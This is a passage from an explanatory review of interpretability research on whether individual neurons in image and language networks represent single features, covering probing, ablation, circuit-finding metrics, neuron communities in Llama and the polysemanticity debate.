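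Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to find single neurons in the Pythia transformers that each carry a feature. To find one for French, they averaged each neuron's activation over passages in different languages and looked for the neuron that best separated French from the rest. An average can't distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns, so they also recorded that neuron's activation on every token. It fired almost only in French text. They found similar neurons for US patent documents and for code in the programming language Go, including one that responded to the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages.

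Gurnee and colleagues then set these neurons to zero. In the smallest model, removing the French neuron increased the prediction loss on French text by an average of 8% and hardly changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, removing one such neuron increased the loss by only 0.2%. The feature is easy to read from one neuron in both models, but the larger model barely depends on that neuron, perhaps because others carry the same information.

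The labels the researchers used to find neurons were often too narrow. Neurons that seemed to detect athletes in a particular sport responded to almost anything about that sport, except for the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but in a broader sample, titles accounted for less than half of its activations and section headings for the rest. The French neuron also fired on French names in text in other languages.

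The result was different for 21 two-word compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something other than their separate words. For each compound, the researchers found many early-layer neurons that almost perfectly distinguished it from pairs containing only one of its words. But on ordinary text, the same neurons fired on a wide variety of unrelated phrases. One that responded to "prime factors" also responded to "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant".

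The model can still recognise "social security" by combining neurons. Three neurons in one layer all respond to it, but the other phrases that activate them mostly differ from neuron to neuron. Each neuron fires more strongly on some other text than on "social security", but the sum of the three separates the phrase almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. Superposition works well here because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. Shabalin and Piotrowski's later results on two-word phrases in Gemma fit the same pattern.

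### Objects in image networks (2017–2020)

In a convolutional image network, a unit is a filter that the network applies at every position, so it produces a map of activations instead of a single number. In 2017, Bau and colleagues introduced a method called network dissection, which compares these maps with the places where a concept appears. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied it to VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They marked the positions where a unit's activation was in its top 1%, and used a second network to mark where each of 1,825 concepts appeared. The score is the intersection over union:

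IoU = (positions marked for both) / (positions marked for either)

A unit counted as a match if its best concept scored at least 4%. This is a low bar for small objects. If a concept covers 1% of all positions, a unit can reach 4% even when less than 8% of the positions it marks fall on the concept. For large objects, the same score can be excellent. If sky covers a quarter of all positions, a unit that marks only sky scores just 4%.

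In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units, the matches covered 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and eight colours. The network had learned about these objects without labels for them. Unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%. Bau and colleagues also used a threshold on this unit to pick out airplanes in ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs, and got a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (guessing gives 50%). They didn't compare this with a classifier on all 512 units, so it is unclear how much airplane information the other units add.

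*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that individual units match meaningful concepts better than random directions do, which supports examining the unit axes.

Bau and colleagues then removed units to see which scenes the network could no longer recognise. For ski resorts, the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered the network's balanced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 scenes hardly changed. Keeping only those 20 units and removing the other 492 left accuracy on ski resorts at 77.7%. Results for the other scenes were similar. None of these units therefore carries "ski resort" on its own, but the network can recognise a ski resort from a few simpler features that are closer to being focal.

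In a network that generates images of kitchens, a threshold on one unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture would contain a large window. Some pictures had windows even though the unit was inactive, so other units can presumably produce them. In a network that generates images of churches, removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% and revealed plausible buildings behind them. Turning on 20 door units added doors to walls but almost never to trees or the sky. These interventions are good evidence that the groups of 20 units play a causal role, but not that any single unit does.

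### The challenge to object detectors (2020)

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argued that such claims depended on lenient measures. They examined thousands of units in AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 categories, using about 720,000 images that it classified correctly. Many units looked extremely selective by two common measures: the share of a unit's 60 strongest images that belong to one class, and the class selectivity index used by Morcos and colleagues.

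One unit seemed to be a detector for monarch butterflies, but it wasn't a reliable one. Of the 60 images that activated it most strongly, 59 showed monarchs, and its class selectivity was 0.92. However, those 59 were only 5% of the collection's 1,241 monarch images, and the unit didn't respond at all to 72 of the 1,241. When the threshold was lowered to catch more monarchs, over 99% of the images above it showed something else.

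That last figure needs some care because it comes from a threshold that maximises "informedness", which is recall plus the share of other images correctly rejected, minus 1. Like balanced accuracy, informedness ignores how rare a class is. Only about one image in 580 showed a monarch. The unit's informedness of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91%, higher than the airplane unit's 85.6%. Airplanes are also rare in ImageNet, making up two of its 1,000 classes. If the airplane unit is wrong equally often on images with and without airplanes, only about 1% of the images above its threshold would show airplanes in a sample with equal numbers from every class. So the two groups were partly describing the same behaviour with different scores.

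Gale and colleagues used a stricter measure that doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. They counted how many images of a class activated a unit more strongly than every image from other classes. For the best unit in AlexNet, only 8% of the class's images did so, and no hidden unit perfectly separated any class from the rest. They also checked the units with the highest dissection scores for buses in three other networks, and none was much better. The 60 images that activated one of these units most strongly included no buses.

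Images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible gave similar results. For fewer than 5% of the units in two hidden layers, at least 80% of viewers saw a familiar object in the images. The same was true for 59% of the output units, which the network had been trained to match to classes.

This is strong evidence against calling the units reliable object detectors. It does not show whether they make other features focal, because the numerical tests on AlexNet covered only the network's output classes. Gale and colleagues suggest that the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other images. That feature could be perfectly focal on the unit even though "monarch butterfly" is not.

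### People and topics in CLIP (2021)

CLIP, OpenAI's network trained to match images with captions, has units that resemble the "Halle Berry" neuron in the human brain. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a Spider-Man neuron that responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costume, drawings of the character, spiders and an image of the word "spider". CLIP has no exact Jennifer Aniston neuron, but a neuron for the television series *Friends* responds to her.

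They found such neurons by looking at the images that activated each one most, at images generated to activate it, and at pictures of English words. Of 50 neurons sampled from the last convolutional layer of the image side, they judged 76% interpretable and another 18% polysemantic but with recognisable parts. With a sample this small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be from 64% to 88%. The judgement also relied on people finding a theme in examples that strongly activated each neuron.

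"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines one neuron, for Donald Trump, using about 650 labelled images that activated it to different degrees. At activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images related to Trump. At lower levels, the neuron also fired for associates such as Mike Pence. This shows high precision at an extreme threshold, but not how many pictures of Trump fall below it. The paper also doesn't compare the neuron with a probe on the whole layer.

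CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it recognises. It represents them with combinations of neurons, often for related topics. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* gives San Francisco as a similar example. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken there, but the researchers found no neuron for the city and no obvious combination of neurons representing it.

The evidence that CLIP uses these neurons is mostly indirect. A finance neuron responds both to piggy banks and to the text "$$$", and adding that text to a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. The text may affect many other neurons too, so this is weaker evidence than clamping one neuron would give. Schwettmann and colleagues (2023) came closer to a direct test in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*. They connected an image encoder to GPT-J, a language model trained only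 on text, and found MLP neurons that turned visual content into related words, including one in layer 14 that detects horses. Intervening on such neurons systematically changed the model's captions.

### Current language models

Recent studies have mostly looked at groups of neurons, but some include single neurons with a clear effect. Arora and colleagues studied questions that Llama 3.1 8B has to answer in two steps. For example, to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They found a neuron in layer 23 that promotes answering with a capital, and steering it changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of the examples. One neuron is therefore often enough to control this feature, which is a step in the model's reasoning rather than a property written in the question.

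Grammatical number appears less focal in the same study. Arora and colleagues needed around 100 to 200 MLP neurons to reproduce how Llama makes verbs agree with their subjects. That figure isn't directly comparable with Lakretz and colleagues' two units, because it covers the whole computation and not just the memory of the subject's number. But it shows that the older result is a poor guide to how many neurons a current model uses for the task.

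A second recent case with causal evidence is a unit that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, though it is in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformer, which was trained to have few connections. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports a pair of neurons in an ordinary model, Llama 3.1 8B, that makes the word "fraction" less likely, as well as many larger groups of neurons.

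### What the successes have in common

Sentiment, grammatical number and the language of a text are all frequent in the training data, useful for predicting what comes next, and easy to phrase as yes-or-no questions. Features with these properties might get their own units, and the toy models of Elhage and colleagues make it plausible that frequency and usefulness play a role.

Some evidence from real networks suggests that frequent features are more likely to get their own unit. Goh and colleagues had the impression, though they did not measure it, that the people with their own CLIP neurons tended to appear often in the data and provoke strong reactions. Trump was the only person with a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. Frequency is clearly not enough, however. The rule that "an" comes before a vowel sound is frequent, useful and binary, yet Shilov and colleagues found that Llama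 spreads it over six neurons, and that removing any one of them does almost no damage.

The evidence that focal features tend to be binary is weaker still, because it partly reflects how researchers search. A probe usually needs yes-or-no labels, so most of the features it finds will be binary. Several of the units are graded. The Trump neuron responds more weakly to Trump's associates than to Trump himself, and the sentiment unit's activation rises and falls over the course of a review.

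A feature's usefulness is hard to test separately, because removing a useful feature can have little effect when the network has backups for it. The French neuron in the largest Pythia model may be an example.

Many of these features also have to persist while others come and go. A text remains French from one token to the next, whatever it is about, and a network has to retain the subject's number when another noun appears. By contrast, only one two-word phrase can occur at a given token, and AlexNet has to name only one object per image. Gale and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Bowers and others in which small recurrent networks developed perfectly selective units when they had to store several words at once, but not when they processed words one at a time. They caution that the size of those networks might also explain the difference from AlexNet.

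Persistence also can't fully explain why some features get their own unit. *How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) studied abstract patterns, such as a tipping point, that can run through a text on any topic. Silencing the neurons for one pattern made a language model name the wrong pattern but still name the right topic, while silencing the same number of random neurons had no such effect. But each set contained 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the model's total, and very few of them served only one pattern or topic. A smaller set might have been enough, since the test doesn't show that every neuron in the set is necessary. Even so, these patterns are persistent and useful, and there is no sign that they have units of their own.

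## How many neurons a language model's predictions depend on

A dimension count gives the number of units from which a researcher can read a feature. To find out how many units a network relies on for a prediction, researchers switch off the others and check whether the network still makes the prediction. In language models, they mostly do this with MLP neurons. The counts range from a handful of neurons for one narrow word choice to hundreds of thousands for everything that goes into predicting a token.

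### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B and judged each one by two scores. Both scores are calculated from a number *m* that measures how well the model does the task. For subject-verb agreement, *m* is the logit (the raw score the model gives to a possible next token) of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, *m* is the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has".

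Let m(M) be the average of *m* for the full model M, m(C) the average when only the circuit C works normally, m(M without C) the average when everything except the circuit works normally, and m(∅) the average when no units do. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. This measure is unrelated to the completeness score of Mueller and colleagues. Suppose the right verb scores 4 higher than the wrong one in the full model, and 0.5 higher when every unit is switched off. If the difference is 3.65 when only the circuit is running, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. If the difference is 0.85 when only the circuit is switched off, its completeness is 0.1.

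The second score, completeness, helps detect redundant neurons that a circuit leaves out. If two neurons carry identical copies of the subject's number and either is enough, a circuit with just one of them has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, which is a bad score, because the other copy still supplies the number when the circuit is turned off. Only a circuit with both copies scores well on both measures.

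In these experiments, switching a neuron off means holding it at its average activation over the data. The neuron still supplies what the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next, so the circuit only has to supply what differs between them. Attention also keeps working while the researchers test MLP neurons. A small circuit is therefore a small set of neurons for choosing between "have" and "has", and the model may need many more to narrow its prediction to those two words.

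### Estimating every neuron's effect at once

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. Switching them off one at a time would take that many runs for each sentence, so researchers first estimate all the effects together, a procedure called attribution. They run the model on a sentence and on a counterpart with the other grammatical number, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and record each neuron's activation in both, *v* and *v′*. Next they calculate the slope of *m* with respect to each activation, which is how fast *m* changes when that activation changes slightly. Backpropagation, the method that supplies gradients in training, gives the slopes for all the neurons in one backward pass. The neuron's score is

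(v − v′) × slope

averaged over many pairs. The *k* neurons with the highest scores form the circuit, and the researchers then test it by actually switching off the others on new sentences.

A slope describes a curve at a single point, so it can be misleading when the curve bends. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slopes at several points between *v′* and *v*. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which takes ten backward passes, and compared the results with those of RelP, which needs only one backward pass.

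RelP changes how the slope is calculated. The MLP blocks in Llama use the function SiLU(x) = x × s(x), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28 at about x = −1.28. The slope there is zero, so multiplying it by −1.28 gives a contribution of zero, which is wrong because the output is −0.28. RelP holds s(x) fixed at its current value, 0.22. The slope is then 0.22, and 0.22 × −1.28 gives −0.28, which matches the output.

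RelP also holds fixed the attention weights and the number by which the model divides each vector to normalise it. Where the network multiplies two activations *a* and *b*, ordinary slopes would assign the whole product *ab* to each, counting it twice, so RelP halves each share. These changes affect only the ranking of the neurons, and the final test uses the original model.

### Subject-verb agreement

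The agreement data came from four simple sentence templates, each with 300 pairs of sentences for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is about 0.04% of the model's neurons, even though the researchers count a neuron separately at each position in the sentence.

The number depends heavily on where in the MLP block one counts. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had used the block's output, the vector that W₂ produces and the block adds to the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues used the activations just before W₂ instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. They propose that this is because the activations have a privileged basis and the output does not. The arithmetic supports this, since one active neuron adds a fixed vector to the output, and that vector generally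 has nonzero entries on almost all of the 4,096 axes of Llama's residual stream. Preserving a single neuron's contribution by selecting individual output entries therefore requires thousands of them.

With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. RelP closed this remaining gap, so part of the neurons' apparent disadvantage came from the method used to rank them. The autoencoder circuits could include the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so the comparison was not biased against them. Results from two Gemma 2 models further supported these findings.

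Matched pairs of sentences are easy to write for grammar but not for most of what a language model does. So Arora and colleagues repeated the search without the counterpart sentences and compared each activation with zero instead. Circuits made of neurons were again considerably smaller than those made of the other kinds of unit, and RelP again found circuits with fewer neurons than integrated gradients did.

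Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to reach a faithfulness above 80%. In their work on two-step questions, the source of the "say a capital" neuron, 257 neurons had high scores on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, for ideas such as "Texas" and "capital". Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name capitals of other states. This is good evidence about the 23, but the other 234 may be harder to understand. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

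### Searching without a task in mind

In both of these cases the researchers chose the task, and they may have chosen tasks that happen to need few neurons. Shilov and colleagues started from ordinary text instead. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts, half of them from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text, and looked for groups of neurons that the model uses together again and again. The search has four steps:

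1. For each prompt, score every neuron by the size of its activation times the slope of the log-probability of the model's top prediction, and keep the top five in each layer.
2. Link two neurons if they appear together in these lists much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Without this correction, neurons that appear in many lists would be linked to almost everything.
3. Divide the resulting network of links into tightly connected groups, called communities. Doing this at six levels of detail picks up both large and small groups.
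4. Set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which are among the most important on more than 20% of prompts, and keep communities of up to 128 neurons.

A group found this way is only a candidate, because neurons can be active together without doing anything together. The researchers tested each one on new prompts by setting neurons to zero at the last token and measuring how far the model's prediction moved. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original probabilities *p* and the new ones *q*:

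D = Σ over tokens of p × log(p/q)

The divergence is zero if the intervention doesn't change the model's predictions. If the model was certain of a token and the intervention cuts that token's probability to 50%, the divergence is about 0.7, using natural logarithms. A cut to 82% gives about 0.2.

A community explains a prediction within a set of layers if it passes three tests. First, removing the community from those layers must cause a divergence of at least 0.7. Second, removing every MLP neuron in those layers except the always-on ones must also cause a divergence of at least 0.7. Otherwise, the layers don't matter for the prediction, and any group of neurons would seem sufficient. Third, keeping only the community and the always-on neurons in those layers must cause a divergence of at most 0.2. The other layers run normally in all three tests, so a community that passes is sufficient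 for what its layers contribute to the prediction, not for the whole prediction.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The clearest community promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". Its six neurons are in six different layers. To check that it works in general, the researchers sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed its tests on them.

| What still works in the six layers | Median divergence |
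|---|---|
| Everything except the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Only four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| The six neurons and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

In the last row, ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers remain. If a model were certain of its prediction, a divergence of 0.053 would mean that the token's probability fell to 95%, and 4.99 that it fell to 0.7%. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. The six neurons also hardly matter for some stock phrases, such as "to give you an example", where the model can presumably predict the next word in other ways.

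Oddly, removing the six neurons does more harm than removing nearly everything in their layers. This may be because some of the other neurons raise the probability of words that can't follow "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

Removing any one of the six barely changes the model's predictions, as measured by divergence on 100 prompts. In this test, only the always-on neurons and the listed members are active in the six layers.

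| Members kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All but those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All but those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect on its own, yet removing it barely changes the model's predictions when the other neurons are active. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". A simplified calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose the next word should begin with a vowel, but words that don't start 4 logits ahead, and each of six neurons adds 2 logits to the vowel words. With all six neurons, the vowel words are 8 logits ahead and get 99.97% of the probability. With five they are 6 ahead and still get 99.8%. With three they get 88%, and with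 none 2%. When the vowel words already have almost all the probability, removing one neuron lowers it very little. The real neurons differ in strength, but the same reasoning applies.

A researcher who removed neurons one by one would therefore conclude that none of the six matters. But in a community of seven neurons that copies a name from earlier in the prompt, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A behaviour may depend on one neuron or on several that can replace each other, and the size of the community alone isn't enough to tell which.

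Other small communities of neurons control a range of behaviours. Nine neurons control whether the model writes "is" or "are" after "there". Without them, the model continues "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" with "is". Another nine, all in the first seven layers, detect a plural ending, and without them the model treats the preceding word as singular. The model needs 32 neurons to close a parenthesis.

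### Addition

Arithmetic gives a rare chance to compare two ways of finding the neurons for the same behaviour. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues started from arithmetic tasks chosen in advance. According to Shilov and colleagues, the team first learned which directions in Llama's activations control the answer, then selected the neurons whose output vectors lie close to those directions. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 that perform addition in base 10. The model uses the same mechanism for sums and for questions about hours, months and weekdays, even though months and weekdays don't come in tens.

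The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond to numbers in repeating patterns with different periods. A neuron with a period of 10, for example, would respond alike to 3, 13 and 23, so it would encode the last digit but not the size of the number. Neurons with different periods can together identify a sum that none of them identifies alone. The answer to an addition problem is therefore distributed, even though very few neurons are involved.

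Shilov and colleagues checked their scoring method against these neurons. The 40 neurons in layer 18 with the highest scores on plain sums included 17 of the 28. For the other kinds of question, they compared against the neurons Feucht and colleagues had identified for each, and found 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. The method therefore finds most of the right neurons but misses quite a few, particularly for sums.

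Their search also produced its own addition community of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19. The counts of eight and 28 are compatible because one method finds the neurons that write to the directions that matter, while the other finds a group that, taken alone, preserves the prediction on the prompts where it passes. If some of the 28 can replace others, the second number will be smaller.

### How much of ordinary text small groups explain

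Using all their communities of neurons, Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. This fell to 8.7% when a single community had to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% when it had to account for at least twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons were enough for 6.7% of the prompts.

Some of this coverage is due to chance. In a smaller run, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities without changing any neuron's layer or any community's size. The shuffled groups covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Perhaps some neurons are so influential that any group containing one of them covers the prompt. The other seven percentage points or so depend on the neurons being grouped correctly.

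A language model sorted nearly 5,300 of the communities by what they do. Of these, 42.3% complete common phrases, and another 19.5% lower the probability of one particular word. Grammar communities made up only 2.9% of the total but 15.3% of the explained prompts, because a rule such as the one for "an" applies widely. Retrieval and computation, which include arithmetic and copying, covered 2.9% of the explained prompts. Most of what this method finds is therefore fairly shallow, though the automatic labels may contain mistakes.

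The true figure could be higher than 10.3%. The method analyses only the last token, so it misses a neuron that detects a number earlier in the prompt and passes it on. At each level of detail, a neuron can belong to at most one community, although it may take part in several mechanisms. Rare behaviours may also appear too seldom in the 10 million prompts to form a group. Shilov and colleagues suggest that training assigns small groups of neurons to frequent computations that need exact answers, but note that frequent behaviours are also the easiest to discover.

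### Everything that goes into a prediction

The studies so far keep most of the model running and test one choice or a few layers. Tigges and colleagues instead turned off neurons throughout Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For every token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

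If the loss were 2, measured with natural logarithms, it would rise to 2.058, and the probability the model typically gives to the right token would fall by about 6%. That is a small effect for dropping more than nine in ten activations. But the neurons that are kept differ from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless. An average over all tokens can also hide much worse predictions on a few of them, and small errors at each step may add up over a long chain of reasoning.

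In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) examined whether the result holds for other models. The reply reversed the earlier test by fixing the rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons a model must keep for each token. The test covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that they have no router and run every MLP neuron on every token.

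The share of neurons that a model needs fell as models got larger in all four dense families. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needs about 20 times as many.

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
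| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models therefore use a smaller share of their neurons for a prediction but a larger number, so a person who wants to account for the whole prediction has more neurons to examine. Part of this increase may come from the test, because larger models start with a lower loss, which makes the same 2.9% limit stricter in absolute terms. The limit is 0.058 for a loss of 2 and 0.087 for a loss of 3.

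The reply also shows that the result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the chosen experts and left intact a shared expert that runs on every token. If the shared expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. When all of these neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Both figures are higher than 7.8% but still below those for the dense Gemma models.

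Routing also complicates the comparison. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens the router sends them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. Nobody has yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

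An 8-billion-parameter model such as Llama 3.1 8B probably needs around 100,000 to 170,000 neurons per token by this test, judging by the largest OLMo and Granite models. Arora and colleagues needed about 200, but those neurons only had to distinguish between two forms of one verb, with all the others kept at their average values. The neurons in this test have to preserve the probability of every possible continuation with the others set to zero, which removes even the information that all sentences share.

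The larger number is also probably higher than necessary, because a strongly activated neuron isn't always important. When Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by activation alone, their communities covered about 2.7% of prompts, compared with 9.9% when they also used the slope. Keeping the strongest neurons shows that a certain number is enough, but fewer might be enough if they were chosen better.

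### Facts

Recalling a fact seems to involve more neurons than choosing a verb form. Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons to make a model get facts wrong, and found that they usually had to switch off many. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds the name "John" both when the question is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

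Breaking a fact can require removing many more neurons than the model needs to recall it if the neurons can replace each other, as those for "an" do. Shone and Dunlap trace recall through several separate paths, which would make such backup likely. In such a model, "the author is John" has no neuron of its own, and someone who removed neurons one at a time to look for one would find nothing. They could still read much of the fact from the neurons on each path if each neuron's meaning is clear.

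## Whether one neuron stands for one thing

A circuit made of neurons is easy to explain only if the neurons have clear meanings. Around 2020, researchers drew attention to polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, and many concluded that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. In late 2026, researchers at the AI startup Goodfire and in Anthropic's Fellows Program argued that this was largely mistaken.

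### The case against neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, made it a standard example and also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. *Zoom In* interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network stored "car" on neurons used mainly for other features, and later neurons could recover it. Neither example showed how common polysemantic neurons are.

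In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer language model with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A rater scored neurons out of a maximum of 14, and the median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) automated the judging in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 and measured how much of the variation in the neuron's activations the explanation accounted for. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a LessWrong post, the explanation accounted for more than half of the variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

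Both results depend on the judge as well as on the neurons. A neuron that follows a simple rule will still score badly if neither the rater nor GPT-4 can spot the rule. The models were also very limited by current standards, and a one-layer network cannot build complicated concepts out of simpler ones.

### Explanations other than superposition

Superposition was the leading explanation for these neurons, partly because the toy models of Elhage and colleagues had shown how it can arise. If it is right, the features that share a neuron are a mostly arbitrary mix, and researchers have to untangle them before they can study anything else.

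However, a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. The same LessWrong post gives three other possible causes. Features may lie at right angles to each other but off the neuron axes, as in code (c). A feature may also be represented nonlinearly, so that no single direction corresponds to it. Or the network may represent its inputs as combinations of parts without having separate features.

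Bricken and colleagues found a further cause when they tried to prevent superposition. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Their explanation uses a model with one neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is certain in that case and has to guess among three tokens in the others. Its average loss is

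¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded from this argument and their experiments that changes to the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic.

The neuron in this example could just as well pair A with C, because every pair gives the same loss. But this is true only if the features are equally unrelated. Suppose instead that A and B are each followed by either of the same two tokens with equal probability, while C and D are each followed by a token of their own.

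| The neuron fires on | Loss if all four features are unrelated | Loss if A and B are related |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 1.17 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A and C | 0.69 | 1.04 |

Now the related pair is clearly better than the unrelated one. A shortage of neurons can therefore make a neuron respond to several things without making it a random mixture. The example doesn't show what happens in a real layer, where many neurons are active together and superposition is possible.

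### A new look at InceptionV1

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that he and his co-authors misread both examples from InceptionV1. If the network stored "car" on the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to recover it by combining their activations. According to Cammarata, no later neuron does. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

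Gurnee and colleagues' "social security" example in Pythia comes fairly close, since three neurons together separate the phrase from almost everything else. But the researchers added up the activations themselves. To meet Cammarata's challenge, someone would have to find a later neuron that adds them up. This standard is reasonable but demanding in a large network, where the reading could itself be spread over many neurons.

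Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. If so, the neuron was always monosemantic, but for a feature nobody had thought of. Any two groups of pictures have something in common, so a shared shape is easy to suggest after the fact, but this explanation can be tested. If it is right, a V shape should activate the neuron even without a cat or a car, and changing the V in a picture of a cat should weaken its response.

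The more important evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained new versions of the same size on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. He judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in the improved network's last layer to be easily interpretable. When he retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were messy again, so better tools for examining neurons can't fully explain the difference.

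He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for specific cars. This counts against the idea that networks mix unrelated things because they run out of neurons, since the smallest versions should then have mixed them the most.

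This is good evidence that polysemantic neurons aren't inevitable, and that a shortage of neurons doesn't always lead to arbitrary mixtures. It is weaker evidence about language models. An image classifier only has to sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, and many of its last-layer neurons may be interpretable because they closely match those categories. The essay's percentages also depend on what Cammarata considers easily interpretable.

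### Neurons that grow offshoots

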